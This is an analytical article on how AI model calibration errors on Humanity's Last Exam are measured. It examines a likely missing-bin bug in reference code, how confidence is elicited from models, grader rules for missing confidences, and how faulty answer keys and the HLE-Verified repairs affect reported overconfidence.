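Roelofs and colleagues propose choosing the number of bins from the data. Their method starts with two equal-size bins and increases the number until accuracy falls from one bin to the next more confident one, then uses the last number before that happened. In their simulations, this worked better than the weather forecasters' correction when models were miscalibrated, but worse when they were perfectly calibrated.

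They also examined whether a better estimate leads to better decisions. For each of ten image classifiers, they used each error measure to choose among three methods of adjusting confidence. They chose the best method for three of the ten classifiers when they used the standard ECE, and for seven when they used their own measure.

Roelofs and colleagues' method assumes that true accuracy doesn't fall as confidence rises. They defend this assumption for classifiers trained in the usual way, but their argument doesn't obviously carry over to a percentage that a language model writes as text. If accuracy is unrelated to confidence, chance will soon make a higher-confidence bin less accurate than the one below it, and the method will stop adding bins after a few. With only one bin, the result is the size of the confidence gap.

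Some measures need no bins, such as one from 2020 by Gupta and colleagues that Roelofs and colleagues describe. It goes through the answers in order of confidence, keeps running totals of confidence and of right answers, and takes the largest difference between the totals. If a model is overconfident throughout, the difference grows until the last answer, so the result is again almost exactly the confidence gap. The choice between these methods matters for models that are close to calibrated, but for a model at 3% accuracy and 90% confidence, they all give about 87.

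### The reference code and its missing bin

The calculation can still go wrong in the code. Scale Labs states that HLE's errors come from code by Hendrycks and colleagues, with its default settings. A library called pytorch-ood includes a calibration function that credits another of Hendrycks's code repositories as its source, and pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics* shows each step:

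1. The function sorts the answers by confidence, lowest first, and puts the verdicts (1 for right, 0 for wrong) in the same order.
2. It divides the number of answers by 100, drops the remainder and creates that many bins of 100.
3. It extends the last bin to the end of the list, so that this bin also takes any leftover answers and holds between 100 and 199.
4. It goes through the bins in a loop. For each one it subtracts accuracy from mean confidence, squares the difference, multiplies the square by the bin's share of all the answers and adds the result to a running total.
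5. It takes the square root of the total.

The mistake is in the fourth step, where the loop runs over `range(len(bins) - 1)` and so skips the last bin. Because the sort puts the lowest confidences first, that bin contains the model's 100 to 199 most confident answers. The function still counts them in the total number of answers, so they affect the result as though they were perfectly calibrated. The formula in *AugMix* includes every bin, so the omission looks accidental.

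If the model is equally overconfident in every bin, the omission multiplies the RMS error by the square root of the share of answers counted. The table shows the effect on tests of different sizes. Its last column is for a model that gives 90% confidence for every answer and gets none right, so the correct error is 90.

| Answers | Bins counted | Answers counted | Highest possible error | Error at 90% confidence, none right |
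|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100–199 | 0 of 1 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 1 of 2 | 50% | 71 | 64 |
| 250 | 1 of 2 | 40% | 63 | 57 |
| 299 | 1 of 2 | 33% | 58 | 52 |
| 300 | 2 of 3 | 67% | 82 | 73 |
| 1,000 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 95 | 85 |
| 2,500 | 24 of 25 | 96% | 98 | 88 |

Going from 299 answers to 300 creates a third bin, which raises the same model's calibration error from 52 to 73.

With 100 to 199 answers there is only one bin, so the loop never runs and every model gets a perfect score of zero. With fewer than 100 answers there are no bins, and the function stops with an error when it tries to extend the last one. It would fail this way on the 87 conjectures that Khaitan and colleagues used and on the 50 assignments in Surge AI's tax test. A crash is easy to notice, but a score of zero on 150 questions could be mistaken for excellent calibration.

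The missing answers are the most confident ones, so the result can also leave out a model's worst overconfidence. Suppose a model gets all 250 questions on a test wrong, giving 0% confidence for 100 answers and 100% for the other 150. The function counts only the 100 answers at 0% and returns an error of zero, when the correct RMS error is about 77.

The same function has a setting that averages the differences without squaring them, which gives the ECE. The omission lowers the ECE by a larger percentage than the RMS error, because the square root in the RMS error reduces the effect. On 2,500 answers with a uniform gap, the ECE falls by 4% and the RMS error by 2%.

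The omission lowers the RMS error by no more than 1% only if a test has at least 5,000 answers, about twice as many as HLE. Changing the loop to `range(len(bins))` fixes the problem for tests with 100 or more answers. Smaller tests also need smaller bins.

### Signs of the missing bin in HLE's figures

Han and colleagues published mean confidences for four OpenAI models, which we can use to check whether HLE's calibration errors have the same fault. For o1, mean confidence is 93% and accuracy is 8.0%, a gap of 85.0 points, but the reported RMS error is 83. For o3-mini, the gap is 82.6 points and the reported error is 80. Phan and colleagues report the same two errors in the HLE paper.

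An RMS calibration error that counts every bin can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. The error reported for o1 is smaller than that gap, and rounding doesn't explain the difference. Even if o1's confidence was 92.5% and its accuracy 8.05%, the gap would be more than 84 points, while an error reported as 83 must be below 83.5.

A missing last bin would explain both figures. If o1 was about equally overconfident across all bins, leaving out 100 of 2,500 answers would reduce a gap of 85.0 to an error of 83.3. o3-mini's results cover only the questions without images. About 14% of HLE questions have images, which leaves roughly 2,150, so the last bin would hold about 150 answers, or 7%. Leaving those out would reduce 82.6 to 79.7. The same calculation for o4-mini reduces a gap of 58.9 to 57.7, against a reported 57. These figures are approximate because the models'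 overconfidence must have varied somewhat from bin to bin.

The random baseline provides a separate check. Its confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so you can calculate the expected error from each model's accuracy alone.

| Model | Reported baseline | Expected with every bin | Expected without the last bin |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 36 | 42 | 36–39 |
| o4-mini | 39 | 43 | 37–40 |
| o3-mini | 42 | 47 | about 41 |
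| o1 | 45 | 51 | 45–48 |

The last column gives ranges because some responses may be missing. With all 2,500 answers, the last bin holds 100, which gives the higher figure in each range. If one response is missing, the function makes 24 bins instead of 25, the last bin holds 199 answers, and the expected error is about three points lower. Random draws would typically move these results by about half a point. All four reported baselines are four to six points below the values expected with every bin, and within about a point of those expected without the last bin.

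o3's own calibration error is harder to interpret. Its gap of 34.7 is so close to the reported 34 that rounding could account for the difference. But if o3's confidence was spread almost evenly over the scale and its accuracy was flat, the error should have been nearer 40, even without the last bin. Either the spread was less even than that description suggests, or accuracy rose somewhat with confidence.

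These calculations make it likely that HLE's published calibration errors leave out the most confident answers. But they don't locate the fault in the code, and a different fault could produce similar shortfalls. Reading the loop in HLE's evaluation code would settle the question.

If the last bin is missing, the true errors of the weakest models are about two points higher than the published ones, so GPT-4o's 89 would become roughly 91. This difference doesn't affect the finding that these models stated very high confidence, and it is far too small to explain the 39-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5. A missing bin is a greater danger when someone applies the same code to a small part of the exam, such as one subject with 250 questions.

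Such partial runs have been easier since March 2026, when Inspect Evals, a collection of tests hosted on a UK government software page, began letting users run its version of HLE on a single category or subject. In December 2025, its developers changed how the program stores confidence because the calibration error had not worked correctly when users ran the exam several times and combined the results. Calibration errors for repeated runs may not be comparable before and after that change, even with the same model and questions.

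## Check how confidence was asked for

A calibration error also depends on how the researchers got a confidence from the model. HLE uses the percentage a model writes at the end of a single response. Other methods can give very different confidences for the same answers.

### The HLE prompt

HLE's prompt asks for an explanation, an answer and a confidence, in that order. Phan and colleagues took it from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2024. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the exam, keeps the same prompt, so any effect of the prompt remains.

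The prompt doesn't define the confidence scale, so it's unclear whether 90% should mean that nine in ten such answers are right. It also doesn't mention a penalty for overstating confidence or offer "I don't know" as an option. A model could write "unknown" with 100% confidence, meaning 100% confidence that it can't solve the problem, and the grader would presumably record a wrong answer given with 100% confidence. Because each model answers each question only once, the results can't show whether it would give the same answer or the same percentage on a second attempt.

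The order of the three parts may raise the stated confidence. What a model has already written influences what it writes next, and by the time it gives the percentage, it has just argued for its answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tests a similar effect by presenting the same answer either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Chat models state more confidence when the answer is presented as their own. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, also found that stated confidence was biased towards a model's own wrong answers.

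### When a model gives no confidence

Under HLE's instructions, the grader enters a confidence of 100 if a response contains no percentage, and enters "None" as the answer if there is no final answer. A response that hits a length limit halfway through therefore probably counts as a wrong answer with 100% confidence.

The table shows the effect of this rule when 5% of responses lack a confidence. In this example, 3% of answers are right, both among responses with a confidence and among those without, and the model states the same confidence whenever it gives one. Each distinct confidence has its own bin.

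| Confidence on the other 95% | Error without the missing cases | ECE with them at 100% | RMS error with them at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| 50% | 47 | 49.5 | 50.7 |
| 20% | 17 | 21.0 | 27.3 |
| 3% | 0 | 4.9 | 21.7 |

The rule would add only about half a point to the errors of the weakest models on HLE, because they already state such high confidence. A model with 3% accuracy that always stated 3% confidence would have an RMS error of nearly 22 instead of zero. The likely coding fault in HLE would lower that to about 5. On 2,500 questions, 125 answers would have an entry of 100, and 100 of those would fall into the bin that the code seems to skip.

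HLE's results tables don't show how many confidences were missing, so readers can't work out the effect of its rule. The missing share varies a lot in other studies. Ding (2026) could read a stated confidence in only 39 of 50 responses from GPT-4.1 mini on a graduate-level science test (*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*). At that rate, HLE's rule would raise mean confidence by 11 points for a model whose stated confidences averaged 50%.

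Ding left the unreadable cases out, which can bias the result in the other direction. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, the September 2026 audit of models working as agents, Anthropic's Fable 5 gave no numeric confidence on four of 122 answers in one condition, and all four were wrong. The audit excluded them and found that Fable 5 was overconfident by 4.6 points on answers with a confidence of 90% or more. HLE's rule would have added the four to that group, raising the figure to 9.1 points. It is safer to publish the number of missing confidences alongside the error. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* similarly treats the readability of stated confidence as a separate result.

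### Other ways to get a confidence

The main alternatives measure different things, and none of them reliably catches a wrong answer that a model gives every time.

| Method | What it measures | Extra cost per question | If the model always gives the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among repeated samples | How concentrated the model's answers are | A full response for each extra sample | Confidence is 100% |
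| Token probabilities | How likely the model is to write certain words after a given text | Small, but requires access to the probabilities | Confidence is usually high |
| Confidence before answering | A forecast of success on the question | One short request | High if the question looks familiar |
| Probabilities over all options | How the model divides its confidence among rival answers | One longer request, or one per option | High unless a rival answer looks plausible |
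| Prompt with a scoring rule | Stated confidence when overstating has a price | From a few sentences to a series of practice questions | High if the error looks certain to the model |

#### Agreement among repeated samples

One way to measure confidence is to ask the model the same question several times with some randomness in the output, group matching answers, and divide the size of the largest group by the number of samples. If seven of ten answers match, the confidence is 70%. With $K$ samples, the confidence can't go below $1/K$, even if all the answers differ. Eight samples give a confidence of at least 12.5%, so on an exam where the model's accuracy is 3%, the ECE is at least 9.5 points.

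Ding analysed 265,000 responses that 53 people collected for a graduate course, with 50 samples per question. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases. That answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Mean agreement was 89% and accuracy was 48%, giving an ECE of 41 points. On AIME, a mathematics competition where each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, accuracy was 17% and the ECE was 30 points. Participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions, but a smaller rerun on 48 GPQA questions with a fixed version also gave an ECE of 41 points.

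In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), Qwen3-8B gave the same wrong answer in all eight samples for 19% of questions about financial reports, compared with 14% for Gemma-2-9B and 5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen was the most accurate of the three, so more accurate models don't necessarily make fewer unanimous errors.

Reasoning seems to make the problem worse. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3, a model that can answer with or without written reasoning using the same weights. Althoubi took eight samples per problem on five tests and calculated how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. Reasoning raised this rate in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model, it rose from 65% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 14% to 26% on AIME. Reasoning also leaves fewer and perhaps different problems unsolved, so Althoubi repeated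 the comparison on problems that each mode had got wrong at least twice. The rate still rose in all nine cases with enough data. High agreement is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct when the model uses reasoning than when it doesn't.

#### Token probabilities

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token before it writes one. One way to measure its confidence in an answer is to multiply or average the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Another, called P(True), shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true or false. In the version used in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), the confidence is the probability of the token that stands for "true".

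A researcher can also calculate confidence from the probabilities the model gives to the digits it could write. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* has the model begin its confidence with "0." and takes a weighted average over the ten possible next digits. Each digit counts as the middle of its range, so 9 counts as 0.95. If the model gives a 60% probability to 9 and 40% to 5, it would most likely write 0.9, but the weighted average is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.79.

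These methods add little computation, but Mei and colleagues point out that leading closed reasoning models generally don't provide the probabilities. Long reasoning also makes the answer tokens less informative, because the model has often settled on an answer before it reaches the answer line. Althoubi describes a study of GPQA Diamond by Bahuguna in which even samples that disagreed with the majority gave their answers with a median margin of 20.52 nats, or odds of about 800 million to one.

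Token confidence also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang kept each answer, its stated confidence and its mark fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they read its token probability. They tested five open models on four question sets, for 20 combinations. Mean token confidence was about 15% after a bare question and about 73% after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. In eight of the 20 combinations, this change switched which had the lower ECE, stated or token confidence. Wherever accuracy was below 50%, token confidence was better calibrated after the bare question, as you would expect, since lower confidence is closer to a low accuracy.

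#### Asking earlier, or about every option

If a model gives its confidence before answering, its own argument can't influence the number. The number is then an estimate of the model's chance of answering correctly, so it can't reflect a mistake in the eventual answer. A model can also be far too confident even when asked first, as in the experiment on open conjectures.

A researcher can also ask the model for its confidence in every possible answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* does this for each of four options in turn. If a model gives 90% to each of four answers and only one can be right, the total is 360%, so the numbers can't be probabilities. Dividing each by the total gives 25%. Open-ended questions have no list of options, but a model can write its own alternatives, as in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025).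 This helps only if the model also gives substantial confidence to the alternatives. If it gives 95% to its usual wrong answer and almost nothing to the others, dividing by the total changes very little.

#### Stating a scoring rule

A prompt can tell the model how its confidence will affect its score. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, the model gets the best expected score only by stating its actual estimate. If an answer has a 3% chance of being right, stating 3% gives an expected Brier penalty of 0.029, and stating 90% gives 0.786. *REHEARSE* (2025) turns such a rule into a game in which the model answers a series of questions, sees its scores, and uses that record when it later states its confidence.

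A rule like this gives a model an incentive not to write 90% without much thought, but it can't correct a mistaken estimate. A model whose best estimate is 90% should still write 90% under a proper rule, even if its answer is wrong every time.

### How much the result changes on the same questions

Small wording changes seem to matter less than the choice of method. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models the same 100 trivia questions, kept their answers fixed, and requested confidence again with equivalent prompts. Stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 points on average. In *Look It Up* (2025), confidence scores from two wordings of the request had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet on 100 questions. But a high correlation doesn't rule out a general shift. If the second wording lowered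 every confidence score by 20 points, the correlation would be perfect, yet the calibration error could change by 20 points.

The effect was larger when Scale also asked o3 to explain its confidence, so we can't assume that every model will be stable. But a change of 4 to 8 points would still leave most of an 85-point gap.

Ding compared three ways of measuring confidence on the same 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini. The ECE was 30 points for agreement, 32 for stated confidence and 39 for P(True), and the model looked overconfident with all three. The stated-confidence figure covers only the 39 readable responses. Averaging the rankings from the different methods gave an ECE of 13, but I suspect much of this improvement is accidental, because rankings converted to a scale from 0 to 100 average about 50 and the model got about half the questions right. On an exam with 3% accuracy, the same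 conversion would give an ECE close to 47.

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open reasoning models on 17 sets of questions. They scored each confidence measure by AUROC, the percentage chance that a random right answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one, so guessing scores 50. In mathematics, stated confidence from one response scored 71, and averaging it over the matching answers among eight responses scored 81. Agreement among eight responses scored 79. Combining agreement with stated confidence scored 84 with only two responses. Meyer and colleagues found no reliable benefit from a similar combination, but their two models made only nine and eight errors, too few to show whether it helps.

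#### Prompt style and reasoning effort

Mei and colleagues (Findings of EACL 2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five sets of questions, using four prompts. The first asked only for an answer and a confidence, the second for step-by-step analysis, the third for a confidence at each step, and the fourth for five guesses with a probability for each. On average, the choice of prompt made little difference to accuracy or calibration. Asking for five guesses lowered the calibration errors of three models but made Claude less accurate and worse calibrated.

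They then varied reasoning effort for Claude and o3-mini. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered the ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, where every model in the study scored below 40%, accuracy rose slightly and the ECE rose by more.

Mei and colleagues separated confidence from accuracy by looking at questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the ECE equals mean stated confidence. With more effort, it rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude, though the answers were still wrong. Calibration errors are therefore hard to compare if the models ran at different effort settings. Models also followed the required format less often at higher effort. Under a rule like HLE's, those failures could raise the calibration error further without changing the models' stated confidence.

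In another experiment, a fresh session received the first session's reasoning and judged how likely the first session's answer was to be right. The answer stayed the same, so only the confidence could change. One prompt was neutral, another told the model to find flaws, and a third also told it to find flaws but left out the original confidence. On a chemistry question that both models got wrong, o3-mini started at 95% and then gave 95%, 75% and 80% under the three prompts. Claude started at 90% and gave 95% each time.

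Across the harder sets, looking for flaws improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude more overconfident. The improvement on SimpleQA doesn't prove that the models had found their mistakes, because lowering every confidence score also reduces calibration error when accuracy is low. On StrategyQA, an easier set, the third prompt slightly increased the average ECE, as general caution would.

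#### The same request, different habits

In the September 2026 audit, two current models responded differently to the same request. The main test had 41 questions about synthetic finance and insurance documents, and each model answered each question three times. The models had to return an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of evidence files. In one condition they received only the relevant documents, and in the other they had to find them among many irrelevant ones.

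Given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol rated its confidence between 90 and 100% on all 123 answers. Its mean confidence was 98.5%, and 82.9% of its answers were right. Fable 5 put 97 of its 123 answers in that range, with a mean of 94.5%, and 94.8% of those were right. It rated another 20 answers at 80 to 89%, and 65% of those were right. With irrelevant documents added, Fable 5 rated six answers below 60%, and only one of the six was right.

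Both models could have used the whole confidence scale, so the way confidence was asked for doesn't by itself explain why GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at the top. However, accuracy was far from zero and the groups of less confident answers were small, so we can't tell from the audit whether Fable 5 would be as well calibrated on an exam where it got almost every question wrong.

### Whether an elicitation fault counts as overconfidence

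If a model can estimate its chances better than its stated percentages suggest, the poor calibration may come from how it turns the estimate into a number. Some evidence supports this. *Certainty robustness* (2026) summarises a 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that token probabilities in large models partly predict whether an answer is right, even if the models don't express this in words by default. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that estimates accuracy from a model's internal activity and then steers the stated confidence to match, which improved calibration by a factor of four to seven.

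That is a large improvement, but it doesn't mean the model already had a well-calibrated estimate. Researchers normally fit such a readout on answers already marked right or wrong, so it can learn the model's average accuracy from the marks. At low accuracy, that alone would remove most of the calibration error.

There is also evidence that inflated confidence doesn't come only from the wording of one prompt. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) identifies internal components that raise stated confidence in a small Qwen model. Six to eight of the top ten components were the same when the search was repeated with three other wordings of the request.

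The opposing view is that people rely on the stated percentage, so an error in it is real whatever its cause. Someone using a closed model usually can't see token probabilities or internal activity. The September audit makes a similar point about analysts and officials who sign off on a model's work and are accountable for it. If they accept an answer because the model wrote 98%, a better estimate inside the model doesn't help them.

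I think this second view is right about the percentages a model writes. If a model regularly writes 95% beside wrong answers, it is overconfident in the sense that matters to its users, even if a better prompt would fix the problem. But the result may not carry over to how a model expresses doubt in ordinary conversation, because most people don't ask for a percentage in HLE's format.

If the grader entered a confidence of 100 for a missing value, that is a measurement fault on either view, because the model never stated it and no user would see it. The first view becomes a serious objection when someone uses a high calibration error to claim that a model *cannot* recognise its own mistakes, since a different method might reveal information about those mistakes that the stated percentage leaves out.

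## Check the answer key and the grader

Calibration error compares a model's confidence with its marks, so a marking error looks the same as misplaced confidence. One HLE question described a complete palsy of the oculomotor nerve, which controls most of the eye's muscles, and asked where the damage was. The official answer was the reticular formation. The nerve's nucleus is in the midbrain, and *HLE-Verified*, the corrected version of the exam, changed the key. Under the old key, a model that answered "midbrain" with 95% confidence would have been marked wrong and looked badly overconfident.

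Marking right answers wrong inflates calibration error most on hard tests, where models are already overconfident and each such mistake widens the gap between confidence and accuracy. On an easy test where a model is underconfident, the same mistake can narrow that gap.

### How much of the gap bad keys can explain

Suppose a share $e$ of the questions have a bad key, meaning that the official answer is wrong or that the question has no single right answer. If the grader follows the key faithfully, these are the only questions on which it can mark a right answer wrong. True accuracy $A^*$ can therefore exceed measured accuracy $A$ by at most $e$. Mean confidence $C$ stays the same, because the model never sees the key, so

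$$A^* \le A + e \qquad\text{and}\qquad C - A^* \ge (C - A) - e$$

Errors in the answer key explain at most $e$ points of the confidence gap, so the gap under a corrected key would be at least the measured gap minus $e$ points. The ECE and the RMS calibration error can't be smaller than the gap, so the same lower limit applies to them.

OpenAI's o1 had a confidence gap of 85 points on HLE. If 15% of the answers in the key were wrong, its true gap would still be at least 70 points. Errors in the key could explain the whole gap only if they affected 85% of the questions and o1 had answered all of those correctly.

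In practice the effect is smaller than the limit, because no weak model answers every bad-key question correctly. If 15% of the keys are bad, a model that answers a fifth of those questions correctly gains three points of accuracy when the keys are corrected. It may lose some of that gain, because a model sometimes makes the same mistake as the question's author, and the corrected key no longer marks that answer right.

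If correcting the answer key raises a model's accuracy from 3% to 6%, its accuracy doubles, but a calibration gap of 85 points changes by only three. Errors in the key can therefore hide half of a model's correct answers while barely changing its calibration error.

### How filtering concentrates bad keys

HLE's difficulty filter removed sound questions that leading models could solve, but a question with a wrong answer key usually passes such a filter because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

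Take 1,000 submitted questions, of which 50 (5%) have bad keys, and suppose that the models solve 70% of the sound ones. All 50 bad-key questions survive, along with 285 of the 950 sound ones. Bad keys now make up 50 of 335 questions, or about 15%. In general, if models solve a share $s$ of the sound questions, the share of bad keys after filtering is

$$e' = \frac{e}{e + (1-e)(1-s)}$$

The share grows quickly as the models used for filtering improve.

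| Sound questions the models solve | Sound questions left, of 950 | Bad keys among the survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 950 | 5% |
| 50% | 475 | 10% |
| 70% | 285 | 15% |
| 90% | 95 | 34% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 84% |

The formula assumes that no model matches an incorrect answer in the key. If the models matched a fifth of the incorrect answers, 40 of those questions would remain instead of 50, and the 15% would fall to about 12%.

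Scale Labs reports that 13,000 of HLE's more than 70,000 submissions passed the difficulty filter. If every question with a bad answer key passed, the filter would have multiplied the share of such questions by about 5.4, turning 5% into 27%. Human reviewers could then catch them, but Phan and colleagues did not require reviewers to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. The organisers also paid for error reports until March 2025 and removed the questions that people had correctly flagged.

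The bad-key questions that survive filtering also tend to be easier than the rest. In the invented example, the models fail all the sound questions that survive, but they may well get 70% of the bad-key questions right, because those weren't selected for difficulty. Their true accuracy would then be 70% of 15%, or about 10%, but their measured accuracy would be zero because the grader would mark those right answers wrong.

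The calibration error that *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes for data with noisy labels doesn't account for this effect. It estimates each bin's true accuracy from its average label noise, assuming that noise affects labels independently and replaces the right label with a random wrong one. On a short-answer exam, a random wrong key would almost never match a model's answer, so the correction amounts to dividing measured accuracy by $1-e$. With 15% bad keys, it would raise an accuracy of 3% to 3.5% and leave an accuracy of zero at zero. It can't recover the 10% in the example because it treats bad-key questions as no easier than the others.

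### How many bad keys auditors found in HLE

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit reporting that about 30% of HLE's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and compared the answers with published literature. The 29% figure includes misleading answers as well as incorrect ones. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

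HLE's makers, Phan and colleagues, replied with lower figures in a later version of their paper, putting the rate of expert disagreement with the key at 15.4% for the whole exam and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health. If one dissenting expert were enough to count a question as disputed, the 18% would become 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure. Much of the gap between the two estimates therefore depends on how many experts have to object. Neither rule measures error directly, because a lone dissenter may have overlooked a relevant paper and a panel may agree on a wrong answer.

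The problem looks worse in physics. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, a team based mainly at Yale University ran GPT-5.6 Sol on 202 text-only physics questions from HLE, and it failed 98 of them on every attempt. Specialists in the relevant subfields attributed 86 of these failures to the question or its answer key, four to the grader and eight to the model. Faulty questions or keys therefore accounted for 88% of the failures, which is about what the filtering formula predicts when a very strong model does the filtering.

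The model's accuracy then rose from 47.3% to 78.7%, mainly because the specialists removed those 86 questions. The number of right answers fell slightly, from about 96 out of 202 to about 91 out of 116, so whether the higher score is valid depends on whether the specialists were right to remove the questions. They could see the model's answers while they decided, which may have swayed them. They also didn't audit the questions the model had passed, so any wrong keys it had matched are still there.

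Removing a faulty question doesn't show that the model had answered it correctly. If a question leaves out an assumption and so has two defensible answers, 95% confidence in one of them is perhaps too high. The upper limit above counts the model's answer to every faulty question as possibly correct, so it errs in the model's favour.

### How HLE-Verified checked and repaired the exam

Researchers at Alibaba, including its Qwen model team, published the most thorough audit, *HLE-Verified*, in February 2026. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain.

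In the first stage, outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution. Several leading models also tried each question eight times, and the researchers compared their answers with the key. Internal reviewers then accepted a question only if they found no fault in its wording or answer. In the second stage, two independent teams of experts proposed repairs to the questions that looked fixable. Models proposed further repairs, and internal experts chose or combined repairs to produce the final version. They aimed to change each question as little as possible and keep it testing the same thing.

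More than 668 questions, or 27%, had correct keys, because many revisions changed only the worked solution, which the grader never uses. Among the mathematics questions that didn't pass the first stage, the experts judged about 60% of the answers valid and 37% invalid. Some questions were classed as uncertain because the reviewers lacked the expertise to settle them. The reviewers repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can settle what is correct, and treated other subjects cautiously.

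Most faulty answers were wrong rather than incomplete or badly formatted. Wrong answers made up 97% of the answer faults in biology and medicine and 89% of those in mathematics.

The researchers ran leading models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs, with five attempts at each question. The revised items in the table below include only those whose question or answer changed.

| Model | Accuracy, revised items (%) | Calibration error, revised items | Accuracy, full set (%) | Calibration error, full set |
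|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.4 → 52.5 | 63 → 28 | 33.4 → 43.3 | 45 → 36 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19.0 → 48.9 | 74 → 45 | 40.4 → 48.2 | 56 → 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.0 → 50.2 | 59 → 27 | 39.0 → 46.8 | 40 → 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14.2 → 48.2 | 70 → 39 | 30.0 → 38.8 | 55 → 46 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 14.2 → 48.5 | 79 → 44 | 30.0 → 38.2 | 66 → 57 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7.9 → 47.5 | 70 → 28 | 24.9 → 36.4 | 56 → 46 |
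| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8.3 → 43.1 | 83 → 47 | 19.9 → 29.0 | 73 → 63 |

Some of these figures may contain errors. Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking have identical accuracies on both sets before the repairs, and several of the gains in the paper's text differ from those in its table by up to about a point.

The calibration errors fell almost entirely because accuracy rose. Adding a model's calibration error to its accuracy gives a rough estimate of its mean confidence. For GPT-5.2 on the revised items, the sum is 77 before the repairs and 80 afterwards. It changes by about three points or less for every model in the table, so the models were roughly as confident as before, even though many more of their answers were marked correct.

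The table also implies that the revised items make up about 26% of the full set, because GPT-5.2 gained 38.0 points on those items and 9.95 on the full set. The same calculation gives almost exactly that share for five of the seven models. Bad keys and bad wording in these items could therefore explain at most 26 points of any model's confidence gap. Accuracy on the full set actually rose by 8 to 12 points.

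The next table applies the estimates to o1's 85-point gap, assuming that each share holds for the whole exam and that o1 answered every faulty question correctly.

| Source of the estimate | Questions covered | Share faulty | Smallest possible gap for o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phan and colleagues | Whole exam | 15.4% | 70 |
| *HLE-Verified*, question or answer revised | Text-only | about 26% | 59 |
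| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | 29% | 56 |
| *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* | Text-only physics | 43% | 42 |
| *HLE-Verified*, revised or uncertain | Text-only, plus uncertain items | about 54% | 31 |

o1 remains overconfident on the exam by at least 31 points even on the most pessimistic estimate. For stronger models, bad keys matter much more. The second-placed model in Scale Labs' ranking has a calibration error of only 20, so if 26% of the questions are faulty, they could account for all of it.

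### How far to trust the repaired scores

Models helped check the keys and suggest repairs, which may have biased the new keys towards answers that models give. Under the published prompts, a model that suggested a repair saw earlier models' responses, and another model chose among the candidates or rejected them all. The researchers treated this output as supporting evidence and left the decision to experts, but an expert who sees several models agree on an answer may find it harder to reject. The audit also gave extra attention to questions that strong models kept failing, so it was more likely to find key errors that lowered models' scores than errors that raised them.

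Repairing an answer key can move it towards the answer a model would typically give. One repaired question was about speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. The task was to give the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was less than 1, because two ways of running the same calculation on a chip give slightly different numbers. The repaired answer is exactly 1, which is correct for the idealised algorithm, but the question's author may have meant to test whether a model knew what happens on real hardware.

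The scores are consistent with this worry but don't confirm it. Revised items make up 26% of the full set, so Grok 4.1 Fast must have scored about 24% on the questions whose wording and key stayed the same, compared with 43% on the repaired ones. For DeepSeek-V3.2, the scores were about 31% and 47%. Favourable repairs would produce this pattern, but so would the filter, because a question that survived it thanks to a wrong key may not have been hard. The unchanged questions also include uncertain ones, some of which probably still have wrong keys. Experts could separate these explanations by solving a sample of the repaired questions without seeing any model's answer.

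Repairing a question's wording also changes models' confidence, which correcting the key can't do because models don't see the key. On questions with faulty wording, mean confidence rose by 1.8 to 11.1 points after the repair, depending on the model. Because models are answering a slightly different question once it is reworded, the change in calibration error comes only partly from corrected marking. The rise also suggests that models partly detect faulty questions, but a drop of 2 to 11 points is a weak warning from a model that otherwise states 80 or 90% confidence.

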